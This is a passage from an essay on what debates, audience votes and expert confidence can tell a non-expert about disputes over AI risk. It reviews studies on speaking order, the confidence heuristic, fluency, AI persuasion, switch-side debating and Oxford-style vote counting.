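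The opponent's speeches also stayed unchanged, so if one side distorted the other's claim, the other side could not object. Exposing such tricks is supposed to be the main benefit of having an opponent. The verbose side offered an extra reason drawn from the story, so judges who favoured it may have been responding to more evidence.

Oddly, the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker, which the average doesn't show. Judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time when neither side's text had been rewritten, 67% when the first speaker's had, and 50% when the second speaker's had. But only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the 71% could easily be ten points too high.

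### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but their design can't separate order from the difficulty of the stories. The correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Judges were right 72% and 66% of the time in the first pair, and 51% and 29% in the second, but the second pair may just have been harder. Six AI models also judged the unaltered debates and picked the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts. This is some reason to think the evidence didn't favour whoever spoke first, though AI judges have biases of their own.

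A better test is to show judges the same debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with AI judges. Gemma, a small open model, chose the true statement 95% of the time when its defender spoke first and 29% when its defender spoke second, even after being given accurate background beliefs. People may not be swayed as much by speaking order, but a comparable experiment with them would be easy to run.

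### What judges noticed and how sure they felt

Ruth may struggle to spot rhetorical tricks and discount them. After giving their verdicts, only 30% of the people who had read a rewritten debate could identify the rewritten side. Even among those who had read an unaltered debate, 49% reported biased arguing, compared with 55% of those who had read a rewritten one.

People who identified the rewritten side had sided with it less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Noticing the rewriting may have protected them from its influence. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a speaker's case may be more willing to call that speaker biased. These people were also no better at finding the culprit, because the rewritten side was right half the time and distrusting it didn't help. Mireille's argument may be sound even if it is full of jargon,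 and Ruth would be wrong to reject it for that reason.

Experience didn't help either. Judges who knew the technique followed it as often as those who didn't. People very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who knew little about them.

Attention to physical evidence seemed to help in one story, about a stolen diamond necklace. Marks from a pair of high heels pointed to the thief, while the side accusing an innocent colonel emphasized the large pockets in his baggy suit. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the rest in 4 of 16. In the easiest story, though, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than those who didn't. Looking for physical clues helps when a story's author has put the answer in one, but the answers to questions about AI risk haven't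 been planted that way.

The judges' confidence did not predict whether they identified the culprit. Of the 107 who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven, fewer than half were right. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found that their most confident human judges were right 75% of the time, well above the average.

The most likely reason is that confidence is informative only if some judges have understood something that others have missed. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 51.5% of the time overall, about the same as guessing, so they had little understanding for their confidence to reflect. The things they noticed may have misled them, because confident judges were slightly more likely to have sided with the rewritten speaker. Carro and colleagues' judges knew a little about some of the subjects, and the debates improved their accuracy.

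In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong gained about twice as much confidence from a single consultant as from a debate. A friend's certainty about who won is therefore of some use to Ruth if debates on that subject usually leave people better informed, but she can't find out whether debates on AI risk do.

### Confident advisers

A speaker's confidence can also mislead an audience. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the adviser's confidence roughly matched their accuracy. The other gave more extreme probabilities. Both were right about the direction of the same number of stocks, yet two thirds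 of the students preferred to hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought this adviser knew more.

Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Advisers may exploit this tendency. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite evidence that some knowingly overstate their certainty because they expect to benefit or fear that admitting doubt will harm them.

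Confident advisers can lose credibility if someone catches them in a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this with two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In one, 48 students read versions of a court transcript. They found a witness who claimed to be absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt, but the reverse was true when the witness turned out to be wrong about when a thief had left a room. In the other, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the confident witness. They changed their minds after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day.

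Readers took those errors as evidence of how far to trust everything else the witness was sure of, even though the errors weren't about the accident itself or who the thief was. Ruth can judge Osman the same way. If he is certain that a company never disclosed a break-in, and she finds the announcement, she has a reason to discount his certainty about future systems.

But she has to look it up, and confident speakers seem to discourage people from checking. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then suggested an answer, with confidence averaging either 95% or 30%, and people could revise their guesses. The researchers invented the advisers and decided which ones were accurate.

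When nobody told participants whether the advice was right, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. Bad advice moved them as far as good advice. When participants learned the truth after each photograph, accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, and advisers' confidence no longer made a clear difference. Participants gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

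In a third version, participants could give up a lottery ticket to learn how accurate the next piece of advice was. An adviser's confidence made them less likely to do so. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% gave up a ticket at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation allowed great certainty. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), expert witnesses were also most credible when moderately confident. A debater who says "I don't know" may therefore seem less credible to some listeners but more credible to others.

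### Fluent lecturers

Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply can come from practice rather than knowledge. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video in which a speaker delivered the same script either fluently to the camera or haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but remembered about the same amount. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues later repeated the test with a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*. Students again thought better of the fluent instructor, but did not consistently score higher on a test of the material.

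In the most famous experiment of this kind, from 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor introduced as "Dr. Fox" give an expressive, entertaining lecture with no real content. The audience rated it highly, and the researchers concluded that a charming speaker could mislead people into believing they had learned something. Critics of student evaluations of teaching have cited the study ever since.

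Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several new groups of students, and each group again rated the lecture highly. But the original questionnaire had no direct question about whether people had learned anything. When Peer and Babad added one, the students said they had enjoyed the lecture but hadn't learned from it.

Listeners can therefore like a performance and still notice that it is empty. This is a reason to be careful with reports that an expert "won" a debate on AI, since some of those reporting it may mean only that they enjoyed listening. The finding is less reassuring about speakers who do have something to say. Dr. Fox's audience only had to notice that content was missing, whereas Ruth has to weigh one expert's case against another's. Carpenter's fluent speaker had real content, and students misjudged how much of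 it they had taken in.

### Persuading people with facts

A speaker can also sound knowledgeable by citing many facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They compared several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a listener's moral values. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

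Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made. About 81% were accurate, but the share tended to fall as the models became more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it concentrated on facts and 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were about six claims per conversation and 16% inaccurate.

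The experiments don't support the conclusion that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The amount of information apparently persuaded people, and the models made more mistakes as they supplied more of it. But among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

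These models had no opponent to correct them, so the study resembles a consultancy more than a debate. But in a public debate, 22 claims would work like a Gish gallop even if the speaker believed every one. Ruth is right to want evidence from a speaker, and she can check some of it later, but while listening she would struggle to tell a speaker with twenty good facts from one with fourteen good facts and six bad ones.

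### Whether AI risk debaters pay for being wrong

To test whether people respond to confidence or fluency, researchers in most of these experiments separated it from knowledge, by making a confident adviser no more accurate than a hesitant one or by giving two speakers the same script. The experiments showed that people use these cues, but not that the cues are useless in ordinary life or that people are foolish to trust them there.

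Outside the laboratory, confidence often goes with accuracy. Sah and colleagues note that the two were correlated in many earlier studies, in which advisers expressed the confidence they actually felt. Some of those advisers earned rewards when the people they advised were right, so they had no reason to bluff. Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications* reports on a 2017 review by the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells, who argue that an eyewitness's confidence is also informative at the first identification, if the police have run the line-up properly. It is much less informative by the trial, when the witness has told the story many times and others may have confirmed it.

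A similar argument supports fluency as a cue to expertise. People usually speak more easily about things they know well, and a fraud who faces detailed questions often starts to hesitate. Both cues work best when bluffing is difficult or carries a penalty.

The consequences of a mistake for an AI risk debater depend on the topic. A researcher who confidently misdescribes how companies train today's models will hear about it from colleagues, some of whom will watch the recording. Forecasts for the next year or two also carry some risk for the speaker. Ruth therefore has reason to give a speaker's confidence some weight on these subjects.

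The central claims are different, because Ruth won't get the feedback that made overconfident advisers look bad in the photograph experiments. If Osman assures her that people will keep control of superintelligent AI and he is wrong, there may be nobody left to blame him. If Mireille says that extinction is likely and it doesn't happen, she can say that the world was lucky or that her warnings worked. Ruth is in the position of the participants who never learned the true weights, and they followed the confident adviser whether or not the advice was good.

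Debaters may even gain by sounding too sure. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers are paid when people follow their advice, whether or not it is correct. A chief executive needs investors, a campaigner needs donors, and an author needs readers. A researcher with none of these interests may still lose friends by conceding a point to the other side.

The confidence heuristic could also favour one side of this dispute regardless of the evidence. LeCun expresses no worry about extinction, while Alexander gives a range of probabilities. A listener who takes certainty as a sign of knowledge will lean towards LeCun, and would lean just as readily towards someone certain of extinction. But if the evidence is as ambiguous as the International AI Safety Report found, a well-informed speaker should sound unsure.

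## Competitive debating, where speakers are assigned their side

Experiments on confidence and fluency vary the delivery while keeping the facts roughly the same. Switch-side debating instead varies the side a speaker argues, because tournaments assign each speaker to both sides over a season. *The World Schools Debate Championship And Intercultural Argumentation* (2010) describes a contest in which teams debate eight topics in eight preliminary rounds. Teams prepare both sides of each topic because they don't know in advance which one they will have.

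In the 1950s, American college debaters debated a single topic all year. The National Debate Tournament's *1955 NDT Results* lists six top-seeded teams that each won six of their eight preliminary rounds. If each team argued four rounds on each side, as was usual in switch-side tournaments, it must have won at least two rounds on each. Whichever side was right, each team would then have won at least two rounds against opponents who were defending the right answer.

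Winning six rounds out of eight does not prove skill, because a team would do that well about 14% of the time if every round were a coin toss. Longer records are better evidence. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions that assign sides at random. On average, these debaters had reached more than seven quarter-finals at such competitions, which nobody could do by winning only when they agreed with their side.

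Competitive debating is the clearest evidence that people can argue well for a position they don't believe. The truth may still give some advantage to whoever defends it. Even so, moralists were troubled that skill didn't require belief. In 1956 The Harvard Crimson described how college debating looked to a critic like Theodore Roosevelt: the forces of good lost "as often as not" because the other side was better prepared, was more fluent or happened to speak last.

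### The quarrel over arguing against one's beliefs

For 1954–55, the Speech Association of America chose the debate topic that the United States should recognise China's communist government. The US government firmly opposed recognition, and Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists had made the subject dangerous. West Point, Annapolis and the Merchant Marine Academy banned the topic, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954). Four teachers colleges in Nebraska also banned it, and Time quoted one of their presidents, who did not want students to "spend half their time arguing the Communist side". The Library of Congress refused to supply information on the topic, as Winstead (1954) reported in *Conflict Focuses On Debate Topic*.

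Ronald Walter Greene and Darrin Hicks examined the quarrel in *Lost convictions* (2005) and a later chapter, *Debating Conviction*. They describe several fears behind the refusals, including that students who spoke for recognition would become more open to communist propaganda and that the speeches would help the enemy. At least one debate director worried that investigators might mistake students for communists. The association kept the topic anyway, and West Point hosted the national championship on it in April 1955, although its own team only watched.

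The ethical argument continued after McCarthy's fall. In 1957 Richard Murphy objected in a journal for speech teachers to tournaments that required students to argue both sides. He regarded debate as a form of public speaking and held that a "public statement is a public commitment", so nobody should advocate a policy without believing in it. His opponents replied that a tournament round was more like a laboratory, where students could safely try out arguments and beliefs.

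In 1966 Dennis Day went further and argued that democracy had more to fear from people with too much conviction. He thought students who had to argue against their own views would learn to express other people's, and would become committed to debate as a way of making decisions. Greene and Hicks, who are less admiring, think the practice also taught students the detachment that a professional class uses to claim impartiality. They also discuss more recent critics, who object that the same detachment turns Black suffering into material for winning rounds.

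Murphy and his opponents agreed that a tournament speech doesn't reveal what the speaker believes, but disagreed about whether that was acceptable. An AI researcher on a public stage makes a commitment in Murphy's sense, so Ruth can usually assume that Mireille means what she says. But the colleges that banned the China topic feared students would come to believe whatever they argued, and later evidence suggests the colleges were partly right.

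### How a coin toss changes what debaters believe

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments between 2019 and 2021, covering 19 motions. The debaters learned the motion and their randomly assigned side, prepared for 15 minutes without doing research, and then debated for about an hour. Just before and after each debate, they estimated how likely various factual statements were to be true. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they thought.

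One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. It came with the statement that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this would help the proposition, the side arguing for the motion.

Debaters assigned to the proposition and the opposition held the same beliefs before they learned their sides. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each group thinking the facts more favourable to its own side. They also differed by about 6 points on how likely the proposition was to win most of the *other* debates on the same motion. Their own ability had no bearing on those debates, so this gap reflects greater faith in the case they had been given.

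After the speakers had listened to the other side for an hour, both gaps remained, at about 5 points on the facts and 8 points on the strength of the case. Neither had changed enough to rule out chance. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked again on the second day and found that about 80% of the post-debate gap on the facts was still there. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

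The bias seems to arise partly because debaters collect arguments unevenly. They went into the debates with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't allow for this when they judged the case. The tournament's adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the effect fairly well, so people in debating circles evidently know about the bias, even though debaters still have it.

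Ruth may give weight to an expert's obvious sincerity, and it does suggest that the expert isn't lying. But these debaters were sincere too, and a coin toss had helped decide which side they believed. A company researcher who defends the firm's safety record every week, or a campaigner who warns of extinction just as often, might become convinced in the same way, with far more practice than the debaters had.

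The measured effect of one debate is small, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory experiments, and nobody has measured the effect of years of such advocacy. A gap of 7 points could not explain why one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 50%. AI researchers also choose their side, often after years of work on the subject, so many of them may have held the belief before they argued for it. Ruth can't tell which came first by watching them. If Mireille and Osman are both sincere, as they probably are, their sincerity gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

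### Whether believers argue better

Sincerity could still affect who wins if believing a claim makes someone better at arguing for it. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Schwardmann and van der Weele manipulated people's confidence about how well they had done on an intellectual test. Greater confidence made people more persuasive, through both their words and their manner. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs already suited their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

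Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for the same effect in AI models. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, drawn mostly from collections of moral dilemmas. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it repeatedly, even when they reworded the question. Four models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and a weaker model judged. All four were more successful when arguing for the answer they had already given.

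Yet the arguments themselves did not seem better. The researchers asked another AI model to compare pairs of arguments by the same debater, without telling it which one matched the debater's own answer. It generally rated the arguments *against* the debater's answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

The judge's leanings may explain the contradiction. It chose the same answer to a question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were debating. AI models learn from similar text, so the judge probably favoured many of the same answers as the debaters. A debater would then win more often with its own answer even if it argued no better for it. People might also mistakenly credit a human expert's conviction for persuading them when they already agreed with the conclusion.

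Even if the effect is real, it comes from believing a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether debaters who argue for what they believe are right more often. In a public debate where both speakers believe their own side, both would have the advantage.

### What a side's win rate measures

Random assignment makes it possible to separate a side's advantage from the speakers' skill, which a debate between Mireille and Osman can't do. Suppose many pairs of teams debate the same motion, and the stronger team in each pair is equally likely to be on either side. Skill then helps each side equally often, so the skill gap that Ruth could not observe in the earlier model averages out. If one side still wins far more than half the debates, the cause must be the motion, the rules or the judges.

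In ten debates at one tournament on the motion "This House Would pause all development of artificial intelligence", the proposition won two and the opposition won eight. Ten debates are too few to treat this as a heavy defeat for the idea of a pause. If the motion was perfectly balanced, so that each side had an even chance of winning each debate, a split of eight to two or worse in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. With five balanced motions, each debated ten times, the chance of at least one such split would be 44%.

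A side that wins two debates out of ten could have a long-run win rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, based on a 95% confidence interval. Researchers would need about 200 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a motion that favours the opposition by 60 to 40.

*Motion Statistics*, a page of results from another tournament, shows how easily small samples can mislead. Each preliminary round had three motions, and each team could veto one. One motion regretted the "dominant narrative" that growing automation is irreconcilable with the future of labour. The side supporting it won only one of six debates, so it seems to have been the harder side. But of the nine teams that vetoed the motion, six would have had to oppose it. If teams veto motions they expect to lose, the debaters thought opposing it was harder. The tournament's software labelled the balance "inconclusive" for both the results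 and the vetoes.

With thousands of debates, the win rate would show precisely how easily debaters can make a case for a motion that judges accept, but not whether the motion is true. If debaters had to argue about whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, each side would presumably win half the time, although one of them must be right.

The rules can also favour one side regardless of which side is right. Debaters who have 15 minutes to prepare and can't look anything up must rely on what well-read students already know. A true claim that depends on unfamiliar evidence will therefore do badly, and much of the evidence about how AI systems behave in training is unfamiliar.

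The wording of a motion also affects the result. Schwardmann and colleagues note that the officials who write motions try to allow reasonable arguments on both sides, so an even split may show only that they wrote the motion well. The motion on AI called for a pause on "all development", which would include programs that read X-rays as well as superintelligence. A judge could think human extinction quite likely and still vote against the motion. The opposition's eight wins are therefore very weak evidence about the size of the risk, even if luck had nothing to do with them.

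### Whether arguing both sides improves judgement

Defenders of switch-side debating, like Day, usually care less about who wins than about what the debaters learn. Some American government agencies seem to agree. Mitchell's *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science* describes how they have used structured debates in intelligence assessment and policy planning, partly to stimulate critical thinking. Their interest in the method doesn't show that it leads them to more accurate conclusions.

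In the tournament surveys, debaters whose politics matched the proposition's leaned towards it on factual questions by 4.6 points more than the others did before the debates, and by 1.4 points more afterwards. This gap may have shrunk, while the gap between assigned sides persisted, because many debaters had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics. At the online tournaments, debaters could also think of an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after debating, up from 2.8 before.

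Experience seemed to help too. Debaters with more than the median number of years of debating showed about half as much bias towards their assigned side on factual questions as less experienced debaters, but they were just as biased about the strength of their case.

These findings only partly support the educational defence. The study had no comparison group that spent the hour doing something else, so something other than the debates may have reduced the political gap. The veterans may have been less biased when they started, or the more biased debaters may have given up the hobby sooner. Nobody in the study had to choose between two disagreeing experts, as Ruth does.

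If Ruth learns that Osman was a college debating champion, she has some reason to expect him to be fairer than most people about the facts. But he also learned to win with whichever side he was given, so she should treat a win over Mireille as weaker evidence that he is right, and a loss as stronger evidence that he is wrong.

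## What audience votes at public debates measure

In an Oxford-style debate, unlike a tournament round, the audience's own opinions decide the winner. A claim that one side "won" a public debate on AI may be based only on a shift in the audience's votes.

Organisers take votes before and after a debate because a single vote at the end would mostly record what people already thought. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared US, found that the side with more support at the start usually had more at the end too. Comparing the two votes is meant to remove that advantage, but it creates other problems.

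### Winning with a fifth of the audience

In September 2016 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether Donald Trump could make America great again. According to Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate* (2016), 14% of the audience agreed beforehand and 83% disagreed. Afterwards 20% agreed and 80% disagreed. The side arguing for Trump won because it had gained six points and the other side had lost three, even though most of the audience still disagreed with the motion.

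A side that starts far ahead has more supporters to lose and fewer opponents to win over. Suppose 70% of an audience favours a motion, 20% opposes it and 10% is undecided. Each side persuades one in ten of the other's supporters, and the undecided voters split evenly. The popular side loses seven points to its opponents and takes two from them, so the unpopular side wins by ten points, even though the speakers were equally persuasive. To avoid losing, the popular side would have to convert its opponents at 3.5 times the rate at which it loses its own supporters. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* that a side nobody agrees with at the start cannot lose.

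Real debates show some of this pull towards the middle. Robin Hanson, another economist, looked at 27 debates for *Why Refuse To Debate* on Overcoming Bias and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained. Both sides can gain when undecided voters make up their minds, so a side that gained did not necessarily win. *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) examined 119 debates and found that popular positions tended to lose support, most clearly on science and technology and much less on economics and politics. *Winning a Debate* found no obvious bias when a side started with between 20% and 50% of the vote, as most do. But the opposing side won six of the seven debates in which at least 60% of the audience supported the motion at the start.

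Since 2012 Intelligence Squared has also recorded how individual voters moved, which shows how well each side converted people. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, 57% of the audience began in favour of the motion, 25% against and 18% undecided. The supporting side converted 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided voters, compared with 26% and 33% for the opposing side. But the opposing side had more opponents to convert, so its 26% was about 15% of the whole audience, while the supporting side's 44% was 11%. The opposing side won because it ended ten points up and the supporting side ended one point down. *Winning a Debate* lists six debates in which the official winner converted smaller shares of both opponents and undecided voters.

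Conversion rates have the opposite bias, since a side that starts with at least half the vote nearly always wins by that measure. Careless voting could be part of the reason. If 60 of 100 spectators always vote for the motion, 20 always vote against it, and 20 pick a side at random each time, the first vote will be about 70 to 30. On the second vote, about five random voters will switch from each side. The popular side will seem to have converted 17% of its opponents and lost 7% of its supporters, although nobody has changed their mind.

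### Votes that move without persuasion

Undecided voters often decide the result. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported the votes from an Intelligence Squared debate on universal health coverage. Support rose from 49% to 58%, opposition rose from 24% to 34%, and the undecided share fell from 27% to 8%. The opponents won because they gained one point more than the supporters, or five votes in a hall of 500. Cato concluded that the opponents had won over more of the undecided voters, but the totals can't show that. The totals would be the same if undecided voters had favoured coverage by 14 points to five and another five points had moved from support to opposition.

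Some of those voters may not really have been undecided. Caplan quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubted that 30% of an audience could have had no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. People may choose "undecided" to seem open-minded, or because they can't tell what the motion means.

Caplan blamed a misunderstood motion for his defeat in a 2013 debate, where he argued for "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". Bet On It's *Debate Results* records that his side lost four points while the other gained 28. In a 2013 Econlib post, he suggested that many people had first voted "metaphorically", to say that they liked immigration, and then voted on the literal motion once the debate made clear that it meant opening every border to every worker. His main evidence was that his own teammate had never believed the literal motion.

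A commenter objected that Caplan's side had lost only four points, so most of the other side's gains must have come from undecided voters. Another replied that those voters might also have misread the motion at first. Caplan offered to bet that he would gain more votes if the moderator explained the motion's literal meaning before both votes, which would be a reasonable test. Voters could easily misread a motion about AI in the same way. Someone might agree beforehand that AI "poses an existential threat", meaning that it worries them, and disagree afterwards because they have learned that the phrase refers to extinction, even if their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

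The totals can also change because people leave before the final vote. If 50 people support a motion, 50 oppose it, and ten supporters leave early, the opponents' share rises from 50% to 56%. After a debate between Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an online commenter counted a shift of six votes in the margin and 20 fewer voters at the end. Another commenter said that, according to the recording, the lower count was due to a rise in undecided voters, so it isn't certain that anybody had left.

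The Soho Forum, a New York debating society, counts only people who vote both before and after a debate, so the result can't shift just because different people voted. But voters can still lie. A committed opponent of a motion can vote for it beforehand and against it afterwards, and appear to have been converted. If five of 200 voters did this, they would move 2.5 percentage points from one side to the other, widening the margin by five points.

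The Forum's director, Gene Epstein, explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that one side's newsletter proposed this before a December debate. That side won by 2.43 points. Epstein has no evidence that the newsletter affected the vote, but the Forum marks the result "open to question". He treats any margin under five points as a dead heat, and 14 of the Forum's 60 debates had margins that small. He also expects dishonest voters on the two sides to cancel out, though that seems less likely when only one side has asked for them.

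### Who buys a ticket

Spectators at these debates chose to come, so even an honest vote describes only the kind of people who attend. Mart (2020), in *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, classified the Forum's first 39 debates. The Forum has a libertarian following, and in debates where only one side defended a libertarian position, that side won 16, lost five and drew two. If many spectators already agreed with the libertarian side, it had fewer votes to gain, which should have made winning harder. Perhaps people with libertarian instincts arrived undecided about the motion and found the libertarian case easier to accept. The Forum may also have attracted better libertarian speakers. Both explanations fit the totals, and neither depends on the libertarian side being right.

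*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) reports a small experiment in which AI systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides, and three people voted before and after each debate. When both systems argued reasonably well, the voters seemed to rely more on their own beliefs about the motion than on how the systems had debated.

The size of the shift also varies with the subject. Drutman calculated each side's share among voters who had made up their minds and found an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winner. The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. He suggests this is because people know less about scientific subjects and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. A large shift on AI could therefore mainly show that the audience had thought little about it before.

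### What the winners did differently

Two research teams have used transcripts from Intelligence Squared US to find out what separates winners from losers. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) covers 108 debates held between 2006 and 2015. Each speaker has seven minutes to open and two to close, with about half an hour of discussion in between.

The researchers first identified each side's talking points, the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. In a debate on whether millennials "stand a chance", one side's included "debt" and "boomer", and the other's "volunteer" and "engage". They then looked for discussion points, words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other used at least twice. Winners used more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did. They also seemed to move further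 from their own talking points, though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

This seems to support Goldman's view that a novice should favour the expert who answers the other's points. In a sample of 50 discussion points, readers judged that the opponents had challenged 26 and supported seven. But in 13 cases the two sides had used the same word for different ideas. Counting shared words also can't show whether a challenge was any good, or whether the winners' opponents simply gave them more to attack.

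Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, analysed 118 debates, including nearly all of the same ones, to separate what speakers said from how they said it. Their program divided each debate into topics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty, and labelled each topic strong or weak for each side. It learned to do this from features of the language that accompanied winning arguments, such as pronouns, emotional words, questions and replies to the other side. It could then estimate which topics were strong in a debate whose result it had not been given.

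Both teams tested their programs by training them on all but one debate and having them predict the result of the one left out. A program that always guessed the same side would have been right about half the time.

| Information used to predict the winner | Zhang and colleagues (105 debates, without ties) | Wang and colleagues (118 debates) |
|---|---|---|
| Words used | No better than chance | 61–64% |
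| Applause and laughter | 60% | 57–59% |
| How speakers used each other's points | 63–65% | Not tested separately |
| All language features | Not tested | 66.1% |
| Language features and topic strength | Not tested | 73.7% |

With topic strength added, the method correctly predicted about nine more of the 118 debates. Wang and colleagues tried several versions of the method. The best result was 73.7% and the lowest was 67.8%. Still, they found some independent support for the idea that winners had stronger material. Three people who didn't know the results read topics from 20 debates. On average, they rated 44.4% of the coherent topics as strong for the eventual winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers, although they often disagreed about which topics were strong.

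In both studies, the program had to name the side that gained more votes. Wang and colleagues call topics "strong" if they tend to persuade audiences, and their readers judged how strong the arguments seemed without checking whether the claims were true. Ruth can't get a truth advantage or a likelihood ratio from either study, because many of the motions have no agreed answer and neither team tried to establish which side was right. In a 2007 debate from the series, the side denying that global warming was a crisis gained more votes.

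Later researchers also predicted votes. *M2P2* (2020) used 852 one-minute clips from 58 of the debates and trained a program to tell whether the speaker's side had won. A weak minute from a speaker on the winning side therefore counted as a winning clip.

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, worked mainly with written debates from the website debate.org. OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the side with more audience votes 86% of the time, while two of the researchers did so 77% and 79% of the time on a smaller sample. Always picking the side that had the last word matched the audience vote 68% of the time. GPT-4 also tended to favour that side, so it may have predicted the votes partly because it had the same bias as the audience. A program or pundit can therefore get better at predicting who will win a debate without getting better at judging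 who is right.

### The Munk Debates as a base rate

By November 2026, the Munk Debates had held 33 debates in which the audience voted before and after. The side opposing the motion won 20, the supporting side won 11 and two were draws. If each side were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the opposing side's lead may be luck. At Intelligence Squared US, the supporting side won 60 of the 118 debates that Wang and colleagues studied.

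The opposing side's lead could also be real. Munk motions are often sweeping claims, such as "climate change is mankind's defining crisis", which may be easier to attack than to defend. In the earlier model with a truth advantage of 0.5, a win between evenly matched sides had a likelihood ratio of 1.65. If opposing a Munk motion helps as much as the record suggests, the ratio falls to about 1.4 for a win by the opposing side and rises to about 1.9 for a win by the supporting side.

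Most swings were modest, with a median of six points. In 14 of the 33 debates, including the 2023 debate on AI, the swing was three points or less. If 2,000 people vote, three points is 60 people, and confusion about the motion or early departures could produce a swing that small.

The largest swing was 28 points, which happened in two debates, one of them on whether men are obsolete. Among Drutman's 119 Intelligence Squared US debates, the largest swing was 46 points, for the motion "Men Are Finished". Both audiences may have heard a surprisingly good case, but they may also have agreed with the motion for fun, since doing so committed them to little.

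In November 2018 the organisers announced a swing larger than any of the genuine ones in the series. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had argued against the conservative commentator David Frum that the future of Western politics was populist, not liberal. The final screen showed 57% support for Bannon's side, up from about 28% at the start, and 43% against. Spectators and journalists were baffled, and one wrote that Frum could not possibly have lost 30% of the hall.

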